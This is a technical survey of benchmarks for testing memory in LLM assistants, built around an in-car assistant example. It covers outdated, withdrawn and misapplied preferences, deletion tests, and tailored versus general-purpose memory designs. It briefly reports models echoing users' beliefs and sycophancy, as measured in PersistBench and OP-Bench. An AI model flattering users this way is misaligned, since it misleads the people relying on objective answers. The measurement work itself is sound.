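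PersonaMem-v2 allows a comparison in which the request stays the same. When Qwen3.5-397B-A17B chose from a list of answers, access to the whole history raised its accuracy from 44.6% to 56.9%. When it had to write the answer itself, the history didn't help, and its score fell from 0.256 to 0.227. Lu and colleagues think the options pointed the model to the relevant preference, which it could then recognise in the history. If so, a list of options has the same effect as a question that names the information. A small model, with 9 billion parameters, scored the written answers and may have missed some good ones.

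*Locomo-Plus* reports a similar result, using requests that depend on an earlier goal or state of mind. In one example, a user who wants to avoid distractions before an exam later asks whether to start a new television series. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the whole conversation in its prompt, scored 71.8 on the original LoCoMo questions and 26.1 on these requests. The researchers also removed the instructions, common in LoCoMo tests, that tell a model what type of question it is answering. These instructions can cue the model to look for something in the history.

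Stored information is also harder to find when the request doesn't name it, and this difficulty caused most of the failures in InMind, the benchmark with the macaron recipe. But Li and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini still failed 20 of 125 requests (16%) when the fact was placed beside the request. The same model failed only 6% to 10% of LoCoMo questions when it had a relevant memory, though the requests about macarons and drug interactions also require outside knowledge.

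The wording of some requests makes the relevant memory harder to find, and InMind includes only these hard cases. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) used TriggerBench, a benchmark that places a constraint in a conversation and ends with a harmless-looking message that should prompt a reminder. In conversations with four to nine user messages on average, embedding search ranked the constraint first in 71% of items about logical consistency, 67% of those about safe coding, 37% of those that depend on timing, and 13% of those that depend on tracking a changing situation. In the last two groups, other parts of the conversation resembled the final message more closely than the constraint did.

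A tester can measure this effect by writing several requests for each preference, some referring to it more directly than others. For Gary, "make the panel the colour I like at night" mentions the preference, "set the panel for tonight's drive" mentions only the device, and "my eyes are tired tonight" mentions neither. The tester should run each request once with the system's own memory and once with the preference in the prompt. If the assistant fails only with its own memory, the problem is in storage or search. If it fails both times, a better search won't fix the failure.

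## Testing for outdated, withdrawn and misapplied preferences

An assistant that turns the panel white on every trip, day or night, for Nora as well as Gary, would pass any test made up only of Gary's requests for night drives. A test that only rewards the use of memory doesn't measure whether an assistant can identify when a preference applies, so it favours systems that apply everything they have stored.

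*OP-Bench* (2026) measures the harm such systems do by marking replies down for irrelevant or repetitive use of memory and for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 with no memory, 56.0 with a plain search of past text, 46.3 with Mem0 and 40.5 with the more elaborate system MemU. Yet Mem0 had more than tripled the same model's utilisation rate in the paired tests of questions and requests. Testers need both kinds of result, because a model with no memory can hardly misuse it, and an assistant that applies everything can have a high utilisation rate.

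There are three errors to test for:

| Error | Gary's preference | Request that exposes it | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | He changed the night colour from blue to white | He asks for the panel to be set for tonight's drive | Blue panel |
| Withdrawn | He dropped the rule about muting the navigation voice | He drives with his daughter | Muted voice |
| Misapplied | He still wants a white panel at night | Nora drives at night | White panel |

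### Outdated preferences and Memora's score

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called Memora, in which ten invented professionals talk to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter. The answer keys come from a simulator's record of every memory that the conversations add, change or delete. A quarter has about 2,000 sessions per person and 1,171 memory operations, of which 37% are updates or deletions.

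Each question has two lists of criteria. Presence criteria name the current facts that an answer must contain, and absence criteria name the outdated or deleted facts that it must leave out. The score is called forgetting-aware memory accuracy (FAMA):

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ × (1 − FAA))

λ = N_forget / (N_presence + N_forget)

MPA is the share of presence criteria that the answer meets, FAA is the share of absence criteria it meets, and each N is the number of criteria on the corresponding list.

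Suppose Gary asks for a list of his settings for night drives. The answer should contain the white panel, the dim panel and the heated seat, but not the blue panel or the muted voice. The assistant lists the white panel, the dim panel and the muted voice. MPA is 2/3, FAA is 1/2 and λ is 2/5, so FAMA = 0.67 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.47. Without the penalty for including the muted voice, the score would be 0.67.

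The penalty is fairly mild. An assistant that listed all five settings would score 1 − 0.4 = 0.60, more than the assistant above, even though its list gives the panel two colours. Exact state match is stricter in a car, because the panel can only be one colour.

The table shows how the penalty changes the monthly results. Each figure is the sum of three task scores (remembering, reasoning and recommending), so the maximum is 300. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers for every system.

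| System | Presence accuracy only | FAMA |
|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 132.2 | 100.1 |
| MemoryOS | 112.8 | 84.3 |
| A-Mem | 112.0 | 81.4 |
| MemoBase | 107.2 | 85.5 |
| Nemori | 105.4 | 90.0 |
| Mem0 | 78.6 | 57.3 |

LangMem leads either way, but Nemori rises from fifth to second. The four systems in the middle are close together and the monthly test has only 150 questions, so their order could easily change in another run. The penalty's growth over time is more informative. It averaged 18.2 points for these systems after a week and 29.5 after a quarter, as outdated records built up in their stores.

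Uddin and colleagues also read 25 wrong recommendations from the best system and attributed 16 to outdated memories. In one, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the assistant recommended a historical biography. MERIT's agents made a similar mistake when they paid an old refund amount even though the search had also returned the new one.

### Facts that change because another fact changed

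A preference can also go out of date without the user saying so. Suppose Gary says that he will want the blue panel again once his new glasses arrive, and on day 25 he mentions that he has picked them up. The panel should now be blue. If he had said only that he wanted white because of his old glasses, the new pair would remove the reason for white without showing which colour he wanted instead, so the assistant should ask him.

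*MEME* (2026) tests both situations. In its Cascade questions, the user states a rule, such as switching to a named drug if diagnosed with high blood pressure, and later reports the diagnosis. In its Absence questions, no rule gives the new value, so the correct answer is that the value is uncertain. The benchmark has 100 episodes of about 35,000 tokens each. The assistant gets credit only if it answers correctly both before and after the change, so a system that never stored the original fact can't pass by luck.

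Six memory systems running on GPT-4.1-mini averaged 62% on exact recall, but 3% on Cascade and 2% on Absence. GPT-4.1-mini scored 3% on both Cascade and Absence with the whole transcript in its prompt, so poor storage and search are not the only obstacles. The tasks can be solved, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% across all six of the benchmark's task types when given only the relevant facts.

Most systems had stored both the rule and the change. In one case, Graphiti's search returned the rule and the old value but not the change. With Mem0, the change reached the answering model, which still gave the old value. Retrieving up to 40 records instead of five didn't help Cascade.

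The largest improvement came from a single text file that Claude Opus 4.7 maintained. When one fact depended on another, Opus recorded the dependency, and when a fact changed, it looked for the entries that depended on it and rewrote them. On 20 episodes, Cascade rose from 0% to 32% and Absence from 8% to 60%, but exact recall fell from 95% to 60% and the cost was about 23 times as high. The same model didn't help Mem0 or Graphiti, because both break conversations into small facts and lose the wording that connects them. The recursive summary in VehicleMemBench is also plain text, so it could keep that wording if the prompt included an instruction to do so.

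### Withdrawn preferences

After a user withdraws a preference, an assistant should stop using it, but an assistant that never stored the preference will behave the same way. A test therefore has to establish that the assistant had stored the preference before the withdrawal.

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tests how an assistant handles changed and deleted facts by asking each question before and after the user requests the change or deletion. It uses 100 scenarios based on *MEME*, each with a chain of related facts spread over several sessions. In the last session, the user changes one fact and asks the assistant to delete another. The assistant must then stop revealing the deleted fact and give only the new answer for facts that depend on the changed one. A request counts as a success only if the answers before and after are both correct.

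| System | Successful deletions, out of 100 | Successful edits, out of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| MilaMem | 47 | 5 |
| Letta | 19 | 6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 4 |
| Recent history in the prompt | 0 | 1 |

The zeros for Mem0 and HippoRAG 2 partly reflect how Goel and colleagues connected them to the test. Mem0 can delete a record by its identifier, but their connection didn't include that function. HippoRAG 2 deletes only exact text, so it can't act on "forget what I said about the navigation voice". MilaMem, the team's own prototype, did best. It hides deleted memories from search, which is enough to change the assistant's behaviour, but it keeps them in a log, which wouldn't satisfy a user who wants the information gone.

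The edit scores are weak evidence of whether the systems recorded the change itself. To pass, an assistant must also work out how the change affects other facts, as in the Cascade problem, and an answer that mentions both the old and the new value fails. The totals also include facts the assistant never knew, so a tester should report how many facts each system knew beforehand and its success rate on those.

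Results from different deletion tests are hard to compare. Mem0 passed 21% of the deletion questions in *MEME* but none in HEAMS, even though *MEME* also requires correct answers before and after the deletion. The two studies used different answering models and prompts, and it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a second history to check that the assistant would otherwise know the fact, instead of asking about it earlier in the dialogue. They wrote 50 long dialogues containing 135 requests to forget something, and made a control version of each with small talk in place of the requests. The assistant has to know the fact after the control version and not reveal it after the version with the requests. This avoids the risk that an early question leaves a trace in the store, but the write phase has to run twice.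 The researchers also check that the system kept the user's other memories, can still learn similar facts, and doesn't reveal the forgotten one when asked indirectly or through role play.

No system met every criterion on more than 1.5% of the deletion requests. Some left information that simple trick questions could extract, and others deleted far more than the user had asked. Xie and colleagues point out that some systems store the same information as original dialogue, extracted facts and summaries, so deleting one copy leaves the others. A system could therefore score well on deletion F1 for its extracted records and still act on a withdrawn preference. Resisting trick questions matters more for protecting a home address than for Gary's navigation voice, so a car test could leave those questions out.

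Both studies require the assistant to understand a request in ordinary language. A tester can also check whether a deletion works once the right fact has been identified. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this with fuzzing, a software-testing method that generates many altered inputs and looks for failures. Its tool, U-Fuzz, makes two copies of a saved memory store, deletes a fact from one, through the system's own memory functions if they are available, and asks both the same question. The test fails if the search still returns the deleted evidence or the answer still uses it. U-Fuzz can also update a fact, after which the new value must rank above the old one, or change something unrelated, after which the answer should stay the same. It also rewords questions and uses the search results from each round to choose what to try next.

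In 8,000 runs per system on LoCoMo, U-Fuzz found an average of 45 distinct failures in Mem0, 54 in MemOS, 62 in Graphiti and 73 in A-Mem, more than three times as many as random changes found. These counts cover every kind of change, and the paper gives no separate total for deletions. They also depend on the number of runs, so they aren't failure rates. Fuzzing is more useful for finding bugs than for ranking systems.

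### Valid preferences in the wrong situation

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 cases, each with a short list of memories in the prompt and a new request. In 200 cases, the memories come from an unrelated part of the user's life. In another 200, they contain the user's beliefs or self-image, and the request calls for an objective answer. The remaining 100 cases require the model to use a memory, which catches models that avoid mistakes by ignoring all memories. An LLM judge marked the replies. For the first two groups, each model answered three times and failed the case if any reply misused a memory.

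| Model | Used irrelevant memories | Echoed the user's beliefs | Failed to use a needed memory fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o used few irrelevant memories but failed more than half of the cases that needed a memory. If the table left out its last column, GPT-4o would look better than Claude Opus 4.5.

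These rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation, because an automated search kept the cases most likely to make models fail. One bad reply in three was also enough to fail a case. The types of mistake and the comparisons between models are more useful than the rates. One common mistake was to apply the user's traits to someone else in the conversation, as an assistant would if it gave Gary's panel to Nora.

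As Pulipaka and colleagues raised the similarity threshold for adding a memory to the prompt, the average failure rate for irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, but failures on cases that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether a model can judge how much a preference should affect its answer, in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* Each case in their benchmark, RPEval, pairs a preference with a request, and the model has to choose one of three labels. "Ignore" means the preference is irrelevant, "Support" that it should be one consideration among others, and "Dominate" that it should determine the answer. For example, if a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep, the preference should not shape the answer.

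People chose correctly in 86% of the "Ignore" cases. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 38%, GPT-4.1 in 28%, GPT-5 in 12% and Qwen2.5-7B in 6%, although the models were prompted to consider whether the preference applied. GPT-4.1 got 96% of the "Dominate" cases right, so it would have scored close to the human 98% on a benchmark containing only those cases. The researchers also argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but their figures don't support this well, because the smallest model did worst.

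Newer models have the same problem when they write their own replies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user can afford it in the first situation, but in the second has only enough wristband credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 recommended hand-poured coffee in the first situation. In the second, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

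Across eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the replies used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the 1,227 pairs, after exclusions. Both replies were right in 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. When the models chose from four prepared replies instead, both choices were right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs, so recognising a suitable reply was easier than writing one.

A test of an in-car assistant can use the same design. The tester asks the assistant twice to set the panel for tonight's drive, once with Gary driving and once with Nora, and counts a success only if both settings are right. An assistant that always or never uses Gary's preference fails.

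### Preferences that spill from work into private life

MemPABench tests the same judgement after months of conversation with simulated users, who show how they want to be helped by reacting to the assistant. Three retrieval systems (Mem0, MemOS and a plain search of past messages) chose the right setting 49.9% to 50.0% of the time, compared with 49.6% with no memory. Only file memory, a text file that the assistant reads in full, did better, at 59.2%.

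To find out why, Li and colleagues examined what reached the model just before it chose. The retrieval systems supplied an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases, and file memory did so in 60 of 111. Searches mostly returned events from earlier sessions. In one case, the plain search found a reminder that the assistant had sent without being asked, but not the user's objection to it, which was also stored. The assistant then chose to send more such messages.

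File memory also followed changes in preferences better, choosing correctly both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% without memory. But it was worse at keeping contexts apart. The four users have 18 preferences that differ between work and private life, such as whether the assistant may act before asking. File memory got both settings right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% without memory. In 26.9% of cases, it applied the right setting for one context to the other as well.

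In a private conversation, one user asked the assistant to handle one task at a time, and file memory recorded this as a general rule. At work, the same user wanted related tasks organised together, but with three of the four language models the assistant still handled them one at a time in every repeat. Gary's preference would likewise be applied at other times of day if its record left out "at night".

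File memory produced an overall gain of 9.6 points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6), which is unlikely to be due to chance. The result on separating contexts is less certain because it rests on only 18 preferences from four users.

### Who decides that a preference does not apply

For outdated and withdrawn preferences, the script determines the correct answer because it records that Gary changed his mind on day 9. Mistakes still happen, though. *MEME* found ten Absence questions whose dialogue stated a new value, and now excludes them.

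Whether a valid preference fits a situation is a judgement, and the studies get it from people in different ways:

- **PersistBench:** human annotators reviewed all 500 cases and confirmed that each one tests what it should.
- **RPEval:** people checked more than 1,000 generated cases and agreed at first on 91.86%. After a set procedure for resolving disagreements, 953 remained.
- **PairPref:** one model wrote the pairs and another checked them. Two people then labelled 200 pairs and agreed on 99.25% of the labels, but this sample came from a revised set, not the one used to test the models.
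- **MemPABench:** a model proposed each user's preferences from television transcripts, and people checked them against the scenes. Where the transcripts gave no usable evidence, the researchers chose the setting themselves.

Labels can be open to dispute even when agreement is high. The people who took RPEval's test without seeing the answers disagreed with 14% of its "Ignore" labels, so 86% is a more realistic target for a model than 100%.

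Using an LLM to decide which stored facts are relevant to a request would bias a test towards overuse. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people judged 3,973 pairs of a fact about a user and a new request, and marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while LLM judges marked 40% to 60%. A benchmark that used the LLM labels would penalise assistants for leaving out facts that most people consider irrelevant.

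People aren't fully consistent about which replies they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of replies and repeated the task three days later. They chose the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested models only on cases where a participant had called one reply much better, because those judgements were more stable.

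For the car, several drivers should label each combination of preference and situation without seeing what any assistant did. The tester can score the cases on which all the drivers agree and keep the disputed ones separate. If the drivers disagree about whether Gary would want his white panel while Nora is driving, an assistant that asks should pass.

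## Comparing scenario-specific with general-purpose memory

Scenario-specific memory is designed for one use, such as driving, and its developers tell it in advance which kind of information matters. General-purpose memory is meant to serve any application without that instruction. Gary's car assistant should remember that he wants a white panel at night, but it can forget Nora's job interview. An assistant that also drafts emails and plans holidays may need to remember both. A company building a car assistant can buy a general-purpose product or design its own tailored memory, and VehicleMemBench tests both approaches.

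### What each design knows in advance

The benchmark's key-value store and recursive summary are scenario-specific, because their prompts say to keep only preferences about the car. Chen and colleagues also tested five general-purpose systems, which received each day's raw dialogue with no such instruction. These were Mem0; MemOS, which manages memories as structured units; LightMem, which compresses information into short-term and long-term stages; Memobase, which organises the user's preferences as they emerge over a conversation; and Supermemory, which searches several layers of storage.

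A tailored writer can skip conversations unrelated to the car. A general-purpose system has to consider storing Nora's interview in case someone asks about it, and each record it stores adds to what it must search later. Chen and colleagues found cases where general-purpose systems kept irrelevant preferences that added noise to later searches.

### Results with two backbone models

The table shows the share of requests that left the car in exactly the right state. The 102 conditional requests depend on a circumstance, such as driving at night. The last column gives the average number of tokens per retrieval in the Gemini runs. The summary needs no search, so its figure is the length of the text in the prompt.

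| Memory | All requests, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | All requests, Qwen3-Max | Conditional, Gemini | Conditional, Qwen | Tokens per retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold memory | 90.6% | 83.6% | 87.3% | 77.5% | 93 |
| Supermemory | 65.8% | 58.2% | 58.8% | 52.9% | 961 |
| Recursive summary (tailored) | 64.8% | 60.6% | 62.7% | 52.0% | 303 |
| LightMem | 60.7% | 52.6% | 59.8% | 53.9% | 170 |
| Key-value store (tailored) | 57.4% | 46.6% | 52.1% | 38.2% | 29 |
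| MemOS | 56.1% | 54.0% | 49.5% | 44.1% | 445 |
| Mem0 | 52.1% | 46.6% | 42.2% | 40.2% | 171 |
| Memobase | 29.4% | 28.2% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 993 |
| No memory | 19.4% | 17.2% | 22.8% | 16.7% | 0 |

Conditional preferences had the lowest average score of the five kinds, at 50.8% with Gemini and 44.5% with Qwen3-Max. Chen and colleagues describe them as the hardest kind for both backbone models and nearly all memory systems, but they scored lowest in only six of the fourteen combinations of memory design and backbone. Memory doesn't account for all of the difficulty, since Qwen3-Max failed 22.5% of the conditional requests even with gold memory.

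### Do the simple tailored designs win?

Chen and colleagues conclude that general-purpose systems often do worse than simple designs tailored to the car. The results for the recursive summary support this, since it scored higher than the general-purpose systems in nine of ten comparisons. In the tenth, Supermemory with Gemini scored one point higher, a difference too small to mean much. The key-value store, which is also tailored to the car, scored higher in only four of its ten comparisons, lower in five and the same in one.

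Much of the average gap between the two groups comes from Memobase, which scored only about ten points above a model with no memory. It also extracted the fewest memories in HaluMem, so it may be poorly suited to this kind of test. The other four general-purpose systems averaged 58.7% with Gemini and 52.9% with Qwen3-Max, compared with 61.1% and 53.6% for the two tailored designs. Dropping the worst system after seeing the results favours the general-purpose group, but the small remaining gap shows that the label alone predicts little about a system's score.

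The two tailored designs differ more from each other. All twelve models that Chen and colleagues tested did better with the summary than with the key-value store, by 13 points on average. The gap ranged from 4.6 points for GLM-4.7-Flash to 32.4 for Doubao-Seed-1.6. Both designs had nearly the same instruction about what to keep, so choosing the wrong format can still lower a tailored memory's score substantially.

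### What else differed between the two groups

The summary is already in the prompt, while an assistant with any other design has to search for the record it needs. In InMind, putting a short profile in the prompt worked far better than searching, so part of the summary's lead may come from avoiding the search. A general-purpose system could have the same advantage if its whole store fit in the prompt.

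The tailored prompts also contain information about the test. The shortened versions printed in the paper mention three of the benchmark's five kinds of preference change (conditions, conflicts between users, and corrections) but not the other two (indirect references and shifts). The next table separates requests involving the three mentioned kinds from the rest, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

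| Memory | Named kinds, Gemini | Other kinds, Gemini | Named kinds, Qwen | Other kinds, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive summary | 66.5% | 62.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Key-value store | 61.1% | 50.9% | 51.4% | 38.5% |
| Supermemory | 64.4% | 68.1% | 54.6% | 64.2% |
| LightMem | 58.1% | 65.1% | 50.2% | 56.7% |
| MemOS | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.7% | 56.1% |
| Mem0 | 51.6% | 52.9% | 43.5% | 51.9% |
| Memobase | 30.0% | 28.3% | 26.5% | 31.0% |

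Both tailored designs did better on the kinds of request that their prompts name, and the general-purpose systems did better on the others in nine of ten cases. With gold memory, both groups of requests were about equally hard, so difficulty doesn't explain the pattern. The wording of the prompts might explain it, or the tailored stores may be too terse to keep a nickname such as "calming atmosphere" or the order in which Gary chose two colours. Chen and colleagues favour a similar explanation for shifts and corrections, and attribute Supermemory's high scores on them to its richer record of time.

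The tested model wrote the tailored stores, while the general-purpose systems wrote their own, and Chen and colleagues describe no tuning of these systems for the car. Testing products without tuning is a reasonable way to measure how they perform as shipped, and *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* also ran its systems at default or recommended settings where it could. But a car maker would probably adjust the settings for its own use, so these scores may understate the performance it would get.

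The amount of retrieved text also varied, from 29 tokens for the key-value store to 993 for Memobase. More text did not reliably help, as Memobase's score shows. Supermemory performed about as well as the summary but returned about three times as much text per retrieval. For a car with a few dozen settings to remember, the summary is therefore a better choice than Supermemory.

### What a domain instruction is worth

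Two other studies varied the domain knowledge built into the memory writer and kept the rest of the design the same. In MERIT, the benchmark of linked agent tasks, Mishra and Mishra first ran a fact store that extracted facts with hand-written text patterns. These patterns missed facts outside their original domain until the researchers tuned them for the other domains. The researchers then replaced the patterns with a general LLM extractor and reran the same tasks.

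In IT operations, replacing the scenario-specific patterns with a general extractor lowered success from 100% to 40% on tasks that needed several facts, from 90% to 75% on tasks with an updated fact, and from 60% to 55% on tasks that needed only one fact. In customer support and personal assistance, success stayed roughly the same. A general extractor can therefore work about as well as the patterns in one domain and much worse in another. However, the 60-point drop comes from a single run on ten series of tasks. The 15-point drop may have been chance, because three runs with the general extractor in a later experiment averaged 90% on updated facts in IT operations, matching the patterns' earlier score.

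The general LLM extractor also seemed easier to mislead. When Mishra and Mishra injected outdated records into the customer support tasks, success fell by 20 points with the LLM extractor and by at most 5 with the patterns. The 20-point fall was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests they ran.

*IFCMemoryBench*, the benchmark on digital models of buildings, comes closer to the comparison a car maker needs because it gave domain guidance to two memory designs. It instructed Mem0 to keep exact quantities, units and material names together as self-contained facts. It gave a file memory a template that kept building-model facts separate from user-supplied facts.

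The guidance raised the file memory's accuracy to roughly that of Mem0 at its default settings, which answered 32.4% of the questions correctly. The same guidance made Mem0 slightly worse, apparently because the extra rule split each specification into smaller pieces. Mem0 might therefore gain nothing from the VehicleMemBench prompt, but this would need to be tested.

A developer can also give a general-purpose engine a formal description of the domain. In *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) describe xmemory, a product their company makes. Its user supplies a schema, which lists the kinds of record to keep and the fields each must contain. A schema for Gary's car could require a person, a device, a setting, a value and a condition. If the writer stored "white panel" without filling in the condition, the software could detect the gap. A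 prompt can include an instruction to fill in the condition but can't enforce it.

xmemory reached an F1 score of 97.1% on its developers' own benchmark, compared with 80.2% to 87.2% for other companies' systems. The developers designed it for exact facts, current states and counts, which suit a schema. They also sell the product, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Whoever writes the schema for that test should not have seen the test requests, because the schema would then leak the answers' format, just as the tailored prompts may have leaked the benchmark's categories.

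### Whether general-purpose systems work everywhere

A general-purpose memory system should do well across many kinds of task. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 memory methods with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the backbone. Some tasks require the agent to remember facts and others to carry out actions, and the memory either lasts for one task or carries over to later ones.

No method ranked best on all three kinds of task. The table shows the average ranks of thirteen memory methods and three models without memory on these tasks, in which an agent could reuse experience from earlier attempts. Lower ranks are better.

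| Method | What it stores | Tool use | Web search | Simulated household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Emb-4B | Past records, for embedding search | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 8.5 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 8.8 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| ReasoningBank | Strategies and lessons from failure | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Embedding search, Mem0 and A-MEM were each the best memory method on one of three kinds of task and worse on the other two. ReasoningBank was the most consistent across the three, but on easy tasks that required applying new knowledge it scored 42.7%, compared with 52.1% for the same model without memory. No memory method beat the model without memory on those tasks. On the hard ones, the model without memory scored 0% and the best method, ACE, scored 13.0%. Some of the task groups behind these ranks have fewer than 30 examples, so neighbouring ranks could easily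 swap.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether memory built in one environment helped in another. It often helped when an agent moved between sets of software tools, perhaps because they involve similar steps, such as checking the result of one call before making the next. The effect was less stable between household tasks, and more often neutral or harmful.

A second comparison makes the cause of such failures clearer. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested eight memory methods, including one that puts the full history in the prompt, as well as an agent that searches the raw text itself. LightMem, one of the general-purpose systems in VehicleMemBench, scored about the same as the full-history method on LoCoMo's questions about conversations (62.0 against 61.5). On questions about an agent's log of household tasks,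 LightMem scored 9.4 and the full-history method scored 26.9.

To find out where information was lost, the researchers had an AI model check whether the answers to 60 questions about agents' logs were still in the store. HippoRAG, which turns text into a network of facts about named things, had kept the answer to 10% of the questions. Its network didn't record step numbers, so it couldn't be used to find the step at which an agent had left a web page. PlugMem had kept the answer to 98%, but its search returned short notes instead of the detailed log, and it scored no higher than 25.0 on any of the three sets of log questions.

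The agent that searched the raw text had the best average rank, 3.67, with the full history second at 4.00. However, that agent was the worst method on LoCoMo, with 45.0. Systems sold as general-purpose thus seem to work best on the material their developers had in mind, often conversation between a user and an assistant. VehicleMemBench covers a different scenario, in which dialogue between passengers is followed by a request that changes the car.

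### Learning what matters to each user

The maker of a general-purpose assistant can't write a narrow instruction about what to remember, because what is worth keeping differs between users. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks for recipes as part of a long project and asks about travel only in passing, and Bob, who is planning a honeymoon and only occasionally wants a recipe. A system that treats them alike fills part of its limited memory with one-off questions.

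The researchers generated conversations for 20 users, averaging 54 sessions each over about 17 months. Before a session was stored, a classifier decided whether it belonged to a long-running project, and the memory system skipped it if it didn't. Mem0 and two other systems ran with a limit of 200 records and deleted the oldest records first when the store was full.

With a perfect classifier, all three systems kept more of the important information and answered more questions correctly than when they stored every session. The gains were largest with limits of 100 and 200 records but still present at 500. Among real classifiers, two simple ones made the systems perform worse than storing everything, and the best one, which kept a running outline of each user's projects, brought only marginal gains.

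With Qwen3-14B, that classifier wrongly skipped 11.5% of the sessions worth storing and stored 28.0% of the passing ones. With gpt-5-mini, it skipped only 1.8% but stored 65.2% of the passing ones. The classifier also kept treating new sessions as part of a long project after the user had finished it and gone back to occasional questions on the same subject.

The gain from the perfect classifier is also an optimistic estimate of the benefit of skipping sessions. The researchers placed nothing worth remembering in the passing sessions, so skipping them could do no harm. Real users reveal preferences incidentally, like the user whose email mentioned sneezing, and a classifier that discarded the whole session would lose that clue. A safer design might extract stable facts about the user from every session and apply the classifier only to details about projects.

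### A fairer comparison

A tester can separate the effect of the domain instruction from that of the memory design by running every design with and without the instruction. The figures below are invented.

| Memory | Told to keep anything useful | Told to keep car preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive summary | 56% | 65% |
| General-purpose system | 52% | 58% |

A test like VehicleMemBench compares the 65% with the 52%, which gives the tailored design a 13-point advantage. The advantage is 7 points when both designs get the same instruction and 4 when neither gets a domain instruction, so the instruction accounts for 6 to 9 of the 13 points. If a product doesn't accept instructions, the tester can filter the dialogue before passing it on, but should report the filter as part of the system.

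The procedure needs a few more controls:

1. Have someone who knows the car's devices, but has not seen the test categories, write the instruction. Adjust it for each design on ten of the fifty histories and keep the other forty for the test.
2. Use the same model to write all the stores, where the product allows a choice.
3. Give every design the same budget for memory text, counted over the whole request. A limit per search would favour an assistant that searches five times. Testing at about 300 and 1,000 tokens would cover the sizes of the summary and of Supermemory's results.
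4. Set the budget before the write phase, so that every system can write records that fit it.
5. Run the summary once in the prompt and once behind a search tool. Where a general-purpose store is small enough, put the whole store in the prompt as well.
6. Add a run with the plain transcript, which the VehicleMemBench paper does not report.
7. Repeat the comparison with at least two backbone models, and count their searches.

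The choice of backbone model can reverse the ranking of memory systems. In *IFCMemoryBench*, Mem0 outperformed the file memory with Grok-4.3 as the backbone, but the file memory did better when Gemini-3.5-Flash read the same stores. Gemini searched Mem0's store an average of 8.1 times per task, while Grok searched it 1.7 times.

Finally, the comparison needs a second domain that the tailored design was not built for. VehicleMemBench's twenty chains about the occupants' lives would be suitable, although a tester would have to write requests and check the answers. One request might be to draft a message asking how Nora's job interview went. The tailored store should fail because its instruction excluded the interview, while a general-purpose system might succeed.

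The tester should run the tailored design in this domain twice. The first run keeps the original instruction, which shows how much performance the company would lose if its car assistant later had to handle messages and errands. For the second, someone rewrites the instruction for the new domain, and the tester records how long that took. If an hour of rewriting restores the score, the summary is a general method that needs a short new instruction for each use. If recovery takes weeks of tuning, as it might with hand-written patterns, the general-purpose system could be cheaper even if it scores lower in the car.

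## Judges, repeated runs, errors and cost

Even in a fair comparison, one memory design can score a point higher than another because of a judge's mistake, a lucky run or an error in the answer key. Before acting on a small gap, a tester has to know how large these effects are and what the higher-scoring design costs to run.

### Checking a judge against people

Unlike VehicleMemBench, most benchmarks use written answers and need an LLM judge to grade them. To check the judge, a tester asks people to grade a random sample of the answers it graded, using the same rubric, without showing them its verdicts or the names of the systems.

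The share of matching verdicts can make a judge look better than it is. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Testers therefore also calculate Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the judge and the person agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 0 for the judge that passes everything and 1 for perfect agreement.

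The largest of the audits below is in *LAZYMEM* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that keeps raw dialogue and condenses it only when a question arrives. Three annotators reviewed all 5,068 verdicts from the paper's main experiments. *A-TMA* (2026) reports a check of 100 answers, and Panthi and Abdelfattah checked 115 judgements of whether a retrieved memory was relevant to the answer.

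| Study | Judge | What it marked | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | LongMemEval answers | 97.4% | Not reported |
| Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | LoCoMo answers | 92.2% | Not reported |
| *EvalMem* | GPT-5-mini | Answers, right or wrong | 96.7% | 0.91 |
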